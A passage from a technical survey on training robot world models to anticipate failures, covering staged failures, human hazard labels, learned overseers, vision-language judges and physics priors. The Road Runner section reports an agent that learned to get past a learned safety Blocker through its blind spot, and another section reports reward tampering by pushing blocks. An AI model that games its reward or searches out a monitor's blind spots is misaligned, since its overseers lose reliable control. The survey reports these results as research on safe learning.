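They then run every altered sequence, in an engineered simulator or on a real robot, and record what happens. This step matters because many altered runs still succeed. In LIBERO-Goal, one set of simulated tasks, 27 demonstrations with six kinds of mistake at five strengths gave 810 altered runs, and only 242 failed. They add both the failures and the successes to the original training data and continue training the published model in the usual way.

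The main test used altered versions of 56 other demonstrations, which gave 484 failures and 1,196 successes. It compared CureWM with a baseline that had the same amount of extra training, but only on the original data. The model under test, Cosmos Policy, gives each planned sequence of actions a value. Optimism here is the share of failing sequences valued above 0.5, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful sequences valued at or below 0.5.

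A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two gives 1. Each cell in the table shows the baseline's result followed by CureWM's.

| Task set | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
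| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

Before the repair, the model was no better than chance at telling success from failure on LIBERO-Goal. Afterwards it was clearly better, though far from reliable. All the deliberately caused failures used in training came from LIBERO-Goal, so the smaller gains on Spatial and Object show that some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks, though none of it carried over to LIBERO-10.

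The 30% figure is the best of four training runs. The others gave 38%, 41% and 43%, so a developer repeating the procedure should expect optimism to fall to about 38%. The test was also easier than it sounds, because most of the 56 demonstrations were in the original training data and only the spoiled versions were new. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations the model had never seen. Optimism on those fell from 28% to 11%, but they came from only three demonstrations.

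### Which mistakes the model learned to recognise

The improvement came from three of the six kinds of mistake. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases and from 0.41 to 0.72 for tilted wrists. It barely changed for the other three. Tilted wrists account for about 59 of the 84 additional false alarms, so the model now seems to flag tilting in general, even when it does no harm.

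With weak grips, the outcome changed abruptly between a strength of 0.4, where none of 56 runs failed, and 0.6, where 40 did. A simulator needs data from both sides of such a boundary, and spoiling runs in graded steps is a practical way to get it. But the repaired model was still poor just past the boundary, and it judged blatant mistakes better than moderate ones. For weak grips, its AUROC was 0.58 at strength 0.6 and 0.93 at full strength, although failures were equally common at both.

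Xu and colleagues also left out one kind of mistake at a time and tested the model on the missing kind. In one group of failures, training without early releases still reduced optimism about early releases from 52% to 23%. Training without wrist tilts, however, raised optimism about wrist tilts from 58% to 70%. Developers can't count on one kind of failure to teach a model about another, so they have to anticipate the important kinds. Amodei and colleagues had the same worry about rules written to prevent foreseen disasters.

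### Why lower optimism proves little

LIBERO-10 has the lowest optimism in the table, at 2.5%, because the model gave low values to nearly everything, including 99% of the successes. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the model is good at predicting failure.

Training on false labels can also make a model look better than it is if developers track only optimism. In one variant, Xu and colleagues labelled every spoiled run as a failure, including the 580 successful records. This model's optimism on the failures used in training was 10%, compared with 17% for CureWM, but the average value it gave successful actions had dropped to 0.15.

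A better measure is the value gap, which is the average value for successful actions minus the average for failing ones. On the 484 test failures and their successful counterparts, the gap was 0.003 for the baseline, 0.103 for the model with false labels and 0.282 for CureWM.

The researchers used the same measure to test whether a model learns more from deliberately spoiled runs than from a robot's ordinary failures. They ran the published policy for 8,000 episodes and recorded 238 failures, most of them on two tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 spoiled runs. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same successful runs and the same amount of training.

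| Training data | Optimism | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| The policy's own failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Spoiled runs | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the model's value estimates for all actions. Deliberately spoiled runs lowered the estimates for failing actions but left those for successful actions almost unchanged. This would be expected from the argument about pairs, since each spoiled run begins the same way as a successful one. None of the policy's own failures began with exactly the same action as its successful counterpart.

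The comparison favours the spoiled runs, however. The test failures came from the same six kinds of mistake, at the same strengths, as those runs, so only one model had trained on the type of failure it was tested on. A fairer test would also include fresh failures by the policy. Xu and colleagues note that the two sets also differ in the type and timing of failures, and they don't claim that a policy's own failures are useless in general.

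Altering runs also produces failures about ten times as often, an advantage that doesn't depend on that test. About 30% of the altered runs failed, compared with 3% of the policy's ordinary runs.

### A real robot arm

The same researchers tested CureWM on a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. The world model, Ctrl-World, predicts video. The researchers first trained it further on successful laboratory runs, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed in reality. For 65 of them, it predicted an ending closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

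The repair used 90 failures, 24 altered runs that succeeded and 31 ordinary successes. The baseline had only the 31 ordinary successes. Over two evaluations with 30 new failures in total, 27 of the baseline's 30 predictions looked like success, compared with 10 of 30 for CureWM. The baseline had less varied data, so some of the difference could come from variety alone. However, when only the 24 altered successes were added to the baseline's data, all 15 of its predictions in the first evaluation still looked like success.

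These counts come from an automated image comparison that overcounted successes. Three people who knew nothing about the project watched predicted videos for 15 of the failures. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of the unrepaired model's videos and in none of CureWM's. The automated counts for the same videos were 13 and 6. The repair helped by either measure, but the original model may have predicted success less often than the 90% figure suggests.

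As in simulation, the benefit didn't carry over reliably. Repairing the model with cube-picking failures improved its predictions for picking up a cube, but repairing it with cup failures before it adapted to the cube scene gave no benefit.

Better prediction also didn't make the robots better at their tasks. Across the four LIBERO sets, the average success rate was 96.8% for the baseline and 96.6% for CureWM. On a separate set of simulated kitchen tasks, 5,000 steps of training with spoiled grasps cut success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. This is probably partly because Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training on failed runs also teaches it to imitate failed actions. Preventing it from learning those actions raised success to 20 of 30 on the drawer and from 23 to 30 of 30 on a door. After 20,000 steps of ordinary training on the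 spoiled grasps, the drawer score recovered to 26 of 30. Developers could avoid this conflict by keeping the simulator separate from the policy.

### Getting more from each failure

Two other groups try to learn more from failures they already have. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on successes and failures, then matches each successful segment with the most similar-looking failure from the same task. Extra training makes the model's internal representations of the two more different. A simple classifier using these representations then distinguished failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.87, up from 0.81 before the matching. The gain was largest shortly before the failure. Early in an episode the score fell slightly, perhaps because there was little to distinguish yet.

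They use the world model to train a robot policy and then discard the model. On a simulated two-armed robot, adding failures to the first stage of training raised the policy's success rate from 82.4% to 83.0%, and the matched pairs raised it to 85.7%. That fits the view that comparisons matter more than failures alone, although the matching stage also involved more training. The evidence from a real robot is weak. In 60 attempts at three difficult tasks, their policy succeeded 11 times and the strongest alternatives 7 times.

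*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) presents a method from the chip maker Nvidia for generating new videos of failures from old ones. The method takes the robot's motion from a recorded failure, inserts it into a scene from a successful run, and has a world model generate what happens next. It produced 75 usable failure clips of a robot handling industrial reels from 23 recorded failures and 26 successful scenes. A failure detector trained on both these clips and real data caught 33 of 36 real failures and raised no false alarms in 41 clean episodes. The best detector trained on real data alone caught 28 of the failures and raised five false alarms.

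The extra clips helped the detector generalise to new scenes, but the world model could generate failures only after learning from real ones. The clips, like the imagined failures of Thomas and colleagues, add no new evidence about physics. If the world model is wrong about how reels bounce, a simulator trained on the clips will learn the same mistake.

### Crashing on purpose

Robotics researchers have long caused failures deliberately when the robot could survive them. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi and colleagues repeatedly flew a small drone into obstacles. They used images from just before each crash as examples of where not to fly, and images from earlier in the flight as examples of safe directions. In the same year, Kahn and colleagues had robots slow down wherever their collision predictor was uncertain, so that the robots could learn from gentle collisions. Neither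 project needed a full world model, because each aimed to predict only whether the robot would hit something, not what would happen to it next.

Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, uses recorded violations to divide the work between two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over when a violation seems likely and steers back to safety. Gronauer and colleagues note that the method needs starting data with both safe and unsafe runs, which can be hard to get on a real robot. When Cao and colleagues reran a version of it on their camera-based tasks, it ended with an average cost of 0.9 per episode and a reward of 6.7, compared with 0.5 and 16.6 for their own method. Recovery RL is older, and a rerun by competitors may not show it at its best, but its low cost suggests that a robot can learn where to stop from recorded violations.

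Failures in all these projects did little harm. A small drone can be light enough to survive a collision, a dropped cup costs little to replace, and someone can reset the scene for the next attempt. Under those conditions, a developer has little reason to leave the hazardous region out of the data. A few hours of staged failures would probably improve a simulator more than weeks of cautious exploration near the boundary.

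### Failures that nobody can stage

Many of the failures that matter most don't meet those conditions. Some destroy the machine, as the pilot's exploration destroyed the rotor head on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter. A company may be able to afford to lose one helicopter, but not the hundred that a training set might require. A chemical plant that explodes can't be used for another attempt. Nobody may injure people to collect data, which is why the Wisconsin researchers pulled a dummy across the road and driving models have to learn about real collisions from accident videos.

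Developers often respond by staging a milder version of the failure, at lower speed or on a smaller machine. This works if the mild version behaves like the severe one. A slow bump is good evidence of where a wall is but poor evidence of what happens in a fast crash, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A car has 100 times as much energy at 20 metres per second as at 2, so a bumper that springs back at the lower speed may crumple at the higher one. A simulator trained on slow bumps could correctly predict a fast collision but then show the car bouncing off undamaged.

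Skids have the same problem. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car needs a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared at 10 metres per second and 8 at 20. The higher figure is close to the limit for many tyres on a dry road, so the slow test may never reach the region where the tyre behaves differently. Engineers can lower the limit by wetting or icing the track, which makes the car slide at a harmless speed. The simulator then gets data from real skids, but on a surface with different grip, and converting the results to a dry road at full speed requires physics or further tests.

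Spoiled runs also work only when someone can observe and label the outcome soon afterwards. A dropped cup is obvious within seconds, but a strained joint may not break until months later. For delayed harms, and for harms too severe to cause even once, a developer may have to ask people what they would consider dangerous instead.

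## Human judgments in place of dangerous experience

People recognise many dangers they have never experienced. A driver who has never gone over a cliff can watch a video of a car rolling towards one and point out where it gets too close. Asking for that judgment takes little effort and hurts nobody. Because it marks a state as bad, it helps the part of a learned simulator that predicts reward or cost, but it doesn't help the part that predicts what happens next, such as how the car falls.

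### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST, in which people judge situations that exist only in a simulator. It has four steps:

1. Collect transitions from the real environment and train a simulator on them.
2. Generate imagined trajectories that are likely to be informative, and ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
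3. Train a reward model on the labels, and go back to step 2 until the person is satisfied with what the model has learned.
4. Put the agent in the real environment, where it plans with the simulator and the reward model.

The reward model is a group of small neural networks that estimate the probability of each label $c$. The developer assigns a fixed reward $R_c$ to each label, and the predicted reward is the average:

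$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

These fixed rewards determine how cautious the agent is. In a navigation task, a good step was worth 1 and an unsafe one −10, so if a step must be one or the other, its predicted reward is negative once the risk of it being unsafe exceeds 1 in 11. In a car-racing game, the values were 10 and −1, to keep the agent from driving too timidly, so the predicted reward is negative only once the risk exceeds 10 in 11.

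Most random trajectories teach the reward model little, so ReQueST searches for ones where the networks' predictions differ, ones unlike those already labelled, and ones with very high or very low predicted reward. The low-reward trajectories add examples of danger, and the high-reward ones expose mistakes. In the navigation task, the first labelled examples led from neutral states near the starting corner to good states at the goal, a little further up and to the right. The reward model at first predicted that states past the goal in the same direction would also be good. The search found this mistake, and labelling those states "neutral" corrected it.

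If $J(\tau)$ measures how informative a trajectory $\tau$ is, and $p_\phi(\tau)$ is its probability under the simulator, the method looks for the trajectory with the highest value of

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectory realistic. Lowering it lets the search reach situations that are unlikely or impossible under the simulator, but the result may not make sense to people.

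### What the first experiments tested

In the navigation task, the agent started far from a trap during training and close to it during testing. The reward model trained with ReQueST classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose labels came only from states they had visited didn't learn about the trap and failed in 75% of tests.

This result is weaker evidence about learned simulators than it appears. The researchers wrote the navigation task's dynamics by hand and replaced the person with a program that knew the true rewards. They also set $\lambda$ to zero, so a query could jump from the starting point straight into the trap, which the agent could never do in one step. They acknowledge designing the task so that realistic queries would fail.

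In the racing game, which did use a learned simulator, unrestricted queries were incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues allowed only trajectories that the simulator could generate from real starting states. Performance suffered most when they left out the low-reward queries, which showed the car leaving the road. The simulator could show this plausibly because it was trained on random driving, during which the car probably left the road at times. Neither task shows that ReQueST can teach an agent about a hazard absent from its simulator's training data.

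Reddy and colleagues point out that random exploration may visit unsafe states, but that developers can reuse one simulator for many tasks instead of exploring again for each one. They also suggest training the simulator on safe demonstrations.

### Careful people in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Their agent sees a small 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

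Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere without falling. They produced about 15,000 trajectories of up to 15 seconds each. A network trained on these recordings learned to predict the next images from the agent's actions.

The labels took only 10 hours. A contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve for each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips followed random actions, and another 200 came from searching for actions with very high or very low predicted reward. Once both models were trained, the agent planned by imagining 128 action sequences of 100 steps, carrying out the first half of the best one, and planning again.

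On the cliff version, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in its best case. Contractors' mistakes caused all the falls in ReQueST's training, and Rahtz and colleagues say they hadn't tried very hard to prevent them. The finished ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples on average. The ordinary agent ate all three, while an agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half its episodes.

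In another version, the danger was that the agent could tamper with its own reward by pushing two red blocks, because the environment communicated rewards through the distance between them. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the episode ended, and it barely learned to collect apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task, probably because its rewards came from people's curves rather than the blocks. The ReQueST agent still touched the blocks more often than it fell in the cliff version, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

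These results are encouraging, but the researchers needed the real environment to choose the reward model's settings as well as to run the final test. They checked how well the resulting agents performed there, which they note would be impossible for a truly dangerous task. They would have preferred to check the agents inside the learned simulator, but its images didn't stay coherent for a whole episode.

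### Removing every accident from the data

The simulator's training data contained some falls and collisions with blocks because the contractors made mistakes. To find out whether the agent needed these accidents, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that included an unsafe state and trained a new simulator on the rest. They then collected new curves on clips from that simulator and trained new reward models, so that no information about the accidents could leak in through the labels. The agent's safety in the final test didn't change significantly in either version of the arena.

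An agent can therefore avoid a danger that is missing from its simulator's training data. When drawing the curves, contractors were instructed to give the minimum score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, whether or not it fell. The simulator could show the edge accurately because the people exploring had been told to visit it, so the agent could stay safe by recognising that the edge was near, without having to predict a fall.

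A simple calculation shows how far this protection goes. Suppose a plan that leads off the edge spends $k$ steps in the zone that people marked as too close, at a reward of −1 per step. Let $G$ be the total reward that the agent expects from whatever the simulator shows after that. If rewards before the zone are zero and discounting is ignored, the agent rejects the plan in favour of a safe one worth $V$ whenever

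$$V > G - k$$

Suppose the zone takes 10 steps to cross and standing still is worth 0. If the simulator shows only a blur beyond the edge, $G$ is about 0, because contractors were told to score unrecognisable images as 0. The dangerous plan is worth −10, so the agent stays put, even though its simulator contains no information about falling. If the simulator instead shows the floor continuing towards an apple worth 0.5 per step for 40 steps, $G$ is 20, the plan is worth 10, and the agent walks off the edge.

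That second case was unlikely in the arena, because nothing beyond the edge could lead the simulator to predict a false reward. The blocks were a harder test because they sat on the way to the apples. The planner also had a weakness that could have raised $G$. To encourage the agent to finish eating each apple, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by walking up to an apple and turning away, and one false bonus late in a dangerous plan could outweigh dozens of steps of warnings.

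The experiment also removed little accident data. Rahtz and colleagues describe the original violations as few, and a few accidents among 15,000 trajectories would hardly have affected the simulator's training. The comparison therefore shows that the agent could do without a handful of accidents, but not whether plenty of accident data would have made the agent safer or the simulator more accurate past the edge.

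The remaining recordings still covered the approach to danger almost completely. A safety filter like the one by Dalal and colleagues, which turns an agent back well before the edge, would also have removed many of those close views. The experiment didn't test that case, and a simulator trained on such data might not show the edge clearly enough for anyone to label it.

### Where warnings stop working

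The condition $V > G - k$ fails if the warning zone is too short, if nobody marks it, or if the simulator shows something attractive beyond it. Rahtz and colleagues give an example of a very short zone, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor and the situation becomes unsafe almost the instant its grip opens. They suggest training the simulator on dropped plastic cups and hoping the lesson carries over, or relying on the agent to stay close to behaviour that people have marked as good.

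People can't label hazards they don't see. Black ice looks like a wet road, so a person watching a clip of a car driving onto it would label the clip neutral, and $k$ would be zero. Rahtz and colleagues expect that people will recognise the dangers in most tasks of current interest, but they worry about future AI systems that tamper with their rewards in ways people can't detect.

People also can't label a danger that the simulator never shows. A simulator trained only on summer driving may not generate an icy road for any sequence of actions, however well the search for informative trajectories works. A simulator can also show the danger approaching and then predict a safe ending, as Vista did when it predicted that a van would vanish. A person asked to mark collisions would correctly label that video as safe, and the reward model would learn from a correct label on a false prediction. Developers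 who use human labels should therefore ask people to mark dangerous closeness as well as collisions, which would catch the problem before the van disappeared.

Warnings are least useful once the agent is already in trouble. Suppose a car is skidding and the agent can either brake hard or steer into the skid. Every image in both plans shows a car out of control, so a person would give them the same poor scores. To tell which plan would leave the car on the road, the agent has to predict how the car moves without grip. The same problem arises when every option causes some harm and the agent has to find the least harmful one. Rahtz and colleagues make the related point that, for helicopter aerobatics, gentle exploration would not be enough and the simulator would need demonstrations of the manoeuvres themselves.

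Avoiding danger can also rule out the best way to do a task. A racing driver gains time by cornering near the limit of grip, and an agent that treats everything near the limit as bad will be slow. To go closer, the agent needs to know where the limit is, which requires measurements instead of human judgments.

### People who block real actions

A person can also judge an agent's actions in the real environment and stop the dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games. A human overseer watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The agent also received a penalty for each catastrophic action it proposed. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions and take over supervising the agent.

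The researchers had to choose what would count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The agents learned to play both games well without a single catastrophe. In Pong, the Blocker also stopped an agent that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes. It stayed in place after training, so it protected agents that no longer avoided bad actions on their own.

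Road Runner was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of that level and earn more points. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Trial and error had amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes, though nobody had designed the agent to fool it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without any oversight, the rate was 0.005.

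All these catastrophes could be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer only had to notice that one was imminent and pick an action that prevented it. Saunders and colleagues didn't test dangers in which the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames before the catastrophe. To prevent those, a person would have to watch for unrecoverable states, and would need to understand the task much better.

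The larger obstacle is labour. The time that the overseer needs is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempt. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. But once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rises to about 100,000. Training the Blocker on such an agent from the start would take about 110 days, for one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year.

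Cautious agents rarely come near danger, so they require a lot of supervision and produce poor training data. One remedy that Saunders and colleagues propose is to use a reckless agent that attempts many catastrophes early on, which would be more efficient if the overseer were reliable. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, but the system that decides when to call must never miss a new danger.

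Blocking an action has the same drawback as a safety filter for someone training a simulator, because the log never includes what the action would have done. The overseer's decision can still be used to train a cost model to treat the action as bad.

### Handing the judgment to another model

More recent methods learn more from each intervention, and some try to do without the person. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several for robots learning in the real world. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be nearly optimal. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections and trains on them. Those recordings could also help train a simulator, since they show recoveries from states that someone considered risky.

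*UniIntervene++* uses a learned agent to decide when to intervene, what to do, and when to hand back control, with a person as a backstop. This addresses the amount of human labour that Saunders and colleagues calculated, but the intervening agent must still learn to recognise danger. If it learns as it goes, it faces the same shortage of examples as the agent it supervises.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, seem to offer a way around this. They are trained on vast amounts of human writing and pictures, so they may recognise dangers that a robot has never recorded. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines one with a world model in a system called FOREWARN. A robot's policy proposes several plans for a task such as picking up a mug, and the world model predicts the result of each. The vision-language model then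 describes these results and chooses the plan that best fits the instructions. It might reject a plan that knocks over the mug, or one that puts the gripper inside a cup of water meant for a guest.

The researchers divided the work this way because language models are poor at predicting the consequences of a robot's detailed movements. They also had to train the language model to interpret the world model's internal numbers. In tests on real robots, FOREWARN improved the original policy by more than 30% and did about 40% better than systems in which the language model had to both predict outcomes and judge them.

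This is good evidence that a language model can judge imagined outcomes, but not that it can make up for missing failures. Wu and colleagues trained their world model on both failed and successful attempts so that it could predict bad results as well as good ones. If they had trained it only on successes, it might have predicted that every plan would succeed in picking up the mug, leaving the language model with no predicted failures to reject.

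Such models may also not recognise danger well in real images. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 34,912 images from robots moving around people and obstacles. The models had no special training for the task and labelled each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came mostly from measured distances. For one robot, for example, a situation was unsafe if the nearest obstacle was less than 35 centimetres away.

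The researchers tried 96 combinations of model, sensor data and number of recent images. No combination recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe images, or about 15 of 1,419. The highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, only 1.8 percentage points above the 71.6% that a program would have scored by answering "safe" every time.

| Correct label | Number of images | Share recognised by Qwen from 32 camera images | With motion and distance data added |
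|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 24,996 | 91.7% | Not given here |
| Potentially unsafe | 8,497 | 30.9% | 50.4% |
| Unsafe | 1,419 | 0% | At most 1.06% |

With only camera images, Qwen, the most accurate of the three models, missed every unsafe situation and most of the potentially unsafe ones. With motion and distance data added, it detected more of the potentially unsafe situations.

These figures probably understate how well the models would work in practice. A model that labels an unsafe image as potentially unsafe still gives a warning, and Farooq and colleagues conclude that such models could support early monitoring if developers choose the setup carefully. The models also weren't given the distance limits used to assign the labels. All three were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

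The models' confidence was not always a useful guide either. InternVL, another of the models, tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones when it received only camera images and a long history. A developer who kept only its most confident labels would therefore have kept many wrong ones.

This test used real images, but a judge of imagined hazards has to work from a simulator's predictions, which may be blurred or wrong in the situations that matter. Before relying on such a judge, a developer would need to compare its verdicts with what actually happened after the same actions, including some that ended in accidents. Neither a person nor a language model can correct a simulator's prediction of a skid without knowing how tyres behave, and engineers usually express that knowledge as equations.

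## Physics equations and engineered simulators

Newton's laws apply to a skidding car as much as to one that grips the road, so a developer who knows the right equations has information about the hazardous region that a cautious agent can't collect. The developer can write those equations into the learned simulator as a physics prior, meaning knowledge that doesn't come from training data. The developer can also run the equations in an engineered simulator, stage accidents there and train the learned simulator on the recordings. Either way, the result depends on whether the equations describe the hazard correctly, and most equations contain numbers that someone has to measure.

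### Known equations with a learned correction

Engineers rarely know every force on a machine, so a common design keeps the known equations and trains a network to predict whatever they leave out. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, used this design to land a small drone. Close to the ground, the airflow from the rotors interacts with the surface and increases the lift. Standard formulas for this ground effect assume a steady airflow, which a landing drone usually doesn't have. The researchers described the drone's motion as

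$$m\dot v = mg + f_u + f_a$$

Here $m$ is the drone's mass, $\dot v$ its acceleration, $g$ gravity and $f_u$ the rotors' thrust. The last term, $f_a$, covers all other forces, including ground effect and air drag. The researchers measured the mass and thrust on a test bench, so they needed flight data only for $f_a$.

An expert pilot flew the drone for just under six minutes, first at heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres and then in random directions. For each moment, the researchers multiplied the drone's mass by its measured acceleration and subtracted its weight and thrust. They trained a network to predict the remainder, $f_a$, from the drone's height, velocity, tilt and motor commands.

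Without the network, the controller left a height error of 13 centimetres on landing. Adding the network reduced this to zero and cut sideways drift by as much as 90%. In a harder test, the drone flew an ellipse that crossed the edge of a table, where the ground effect stops abruptly. With a network trained on extra flights near the table, the height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres.

The equation also helps in states that the pilot never visited. The drone has a mass of 1.47 kilograms, so gravity pulls it down with 14.4 newtons. If it is level and its rotors produce 10 newtons, the uncorrected equation predicts a downward acceleration of 3.0 metres per second squared, whatever its height or speed. An error of 1 newton in the learned correction changes that prediction by only 0.7 metres per second squared. A network without the equation would also have to learn the effects of gravity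 and thrust from the flights, and could get them badly wrong in states the flights didn't cover.

The correction itself may also be wrong at speeds outside the range of the pilot's flights. Those flights covered vertical speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and the researchers also plotted the network's predictions for descents at 1 to 2 metres per second. They had limited how sharply the network's output could change with its input, and the predictions continued smoothly into the new range. Without that limit, the predictions were much more erratic, and the controller could produce commands that crashed the drone. Shi and colleagues describe the smooth predictions as generalising to new conditions, but they don't compare them with measured forces at those speeds, so the smoothness doesn't show that the predictions are accurate.

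Their proof of stability has the same weakness. It assumes that the network's error never exceeds some value $\epsilon_m$, but nobody can measure $\epsilon_m$ for a manoeuvre that hasn't been flown. Under this assumption, the drone stays within a distance of its planned path that is proportional to $\epsilon_m$.

The equation also has no term for contact with the ground. That is fine for a controller that lands gently, but a simulator built from the equation would not stop a fast-falling drone at the floor. Engineers could add a contact force, but they would need to know how stiff the landing gear is and how hard an impact it can withstand.

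### How wrong the correction could be

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, used the same kind of equation for a drone that practises landing faster and faster. Their network predicts a range for the missing force $y$ instead of a single value. The prediction for a state $x$ has the form

$$P(y\mid x) \;\propto\; P_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)\,\theta^\top\Phi(x,y)\big)$$

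$P_0$ is a guess made before seeing any data, and the exponential contains what the network has learned. The factor $r(x)$ compares how common the state is in the training data with how common it is in the planned flight. Where the training data hardly cover the planned flight, $r(x)$ is close to zero, so the exponential is close to 1 and the prediction returns to $P_0$. For the drone, $P_0$ was centred on zero, so the prediction returned to the known physics with a wide margin of error. This is a sensible default, because an ordinary network would extend whatever trend it had learned and might give no warning.

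The researchers also derive a limit on the worst error at a distance $d$ from the training data. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{error} \;\le\; a + (L + \hat L)\,d$$

where $a$ depends on the fit to the data, and $L$ and $\hat L$ are the steepest slopes of the true force and of the network. As in the braking test, the possible error grows with distance from the data, and the developer has to know $L$.

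The drone in their test starts 1.5 metres up and has a set of candidate landings. Each has a setting $C$, which gives it a top descent speed of about $0.55\,C$ metres per second. For each candidate, the algorithm works out how far the drone might stray from the plan. It discards any landing that might hit the ground at more than 1 metre per second, flies the fastest one left, and retrains the network on the result. In simulation, the drone started with slow landings and moved on to faster ones without crashing. It ended up faster than versions that used Gaussian processes, whose settings the researchers found hard to tune.

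This is weaker evidence for the safety guarantee than it may seem. The exact limit was too hard to evaluate, so for the drone the researchers used one standard deviation of the network's prediction at the most uncertain point of the flight. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of errors at such a point would be larger. The simulated ground effect was also a network, trained on real flight data from the earlier project. At speeds beyond those flights, the force treated as true was an extrapolation, so the test doesn't show how real air behaves there.

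### The missing number in a tyre

A drone's ground effect is a small correction to a well-understood motion. In other cases, the part that engineers don't know decides whether there is an accident. Consider a tyre that carries a load of 7,000 newtons. Its slip angle is the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the direction in which it travels. Suppose each degree of slip produces 1,500 newtons of sideways force, until the force reaches a cap equal to the grip of the road times the load:

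$$F(\alpha) = \min\big(1500\,\alpha,\; 7000\,\mu\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the slip angle in degrees and $\mu$ is the grip. A cautious car never exceeds 3 degrees. The table gives the sideways force in newtons for two possible values of the grip, and for a model that leaves out the cap.

| Slip angle | Grip of 0.9 | Grip of 0.7 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 3° | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
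| 4° | 6,000 | 4,900 | 6,000 |
| 10° | 6,300 | 4,900 | 15,000 |

The cautious car's data determine the slope exactly but barely constrain the grip. Any grip above 0.64 fits the data perfectly, and so does a model with no cap.

If all four tyres behave alike, the fastest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius $R$ is $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $\mu$ is the grip and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On a 50-metre bend, that is 21.0 metres per second with a grip of 0.9 and 18.5 with a grip of 0.7, so a car that enters at 20 metres per second gets round with the higher grip but slides off with the lower. The model without a cap would give a limit of 32 metres per second at 10 degrees of slip.

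Including the cap still helps a lot, because it leaves only one number unknown, the grip. One slide on an empty test track would be enough to measure that surface's grip, and the equation would then give the force at every slip angle, whereas a network without the equation would need slides at many angles. Until the grip is measured, the car can use the lowest value that fits its data and take the bend at 17.8 metres per second or less.

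Real tyres lose their grip more gradually, so safe data can contain a hint of the cap. Suppose the force follows a smooth curve with the same starting slope and the same caps:

$$F(\alpha) = 7000\,\mu\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{1500\,\alpha}{7000\,\mu}\right)$$

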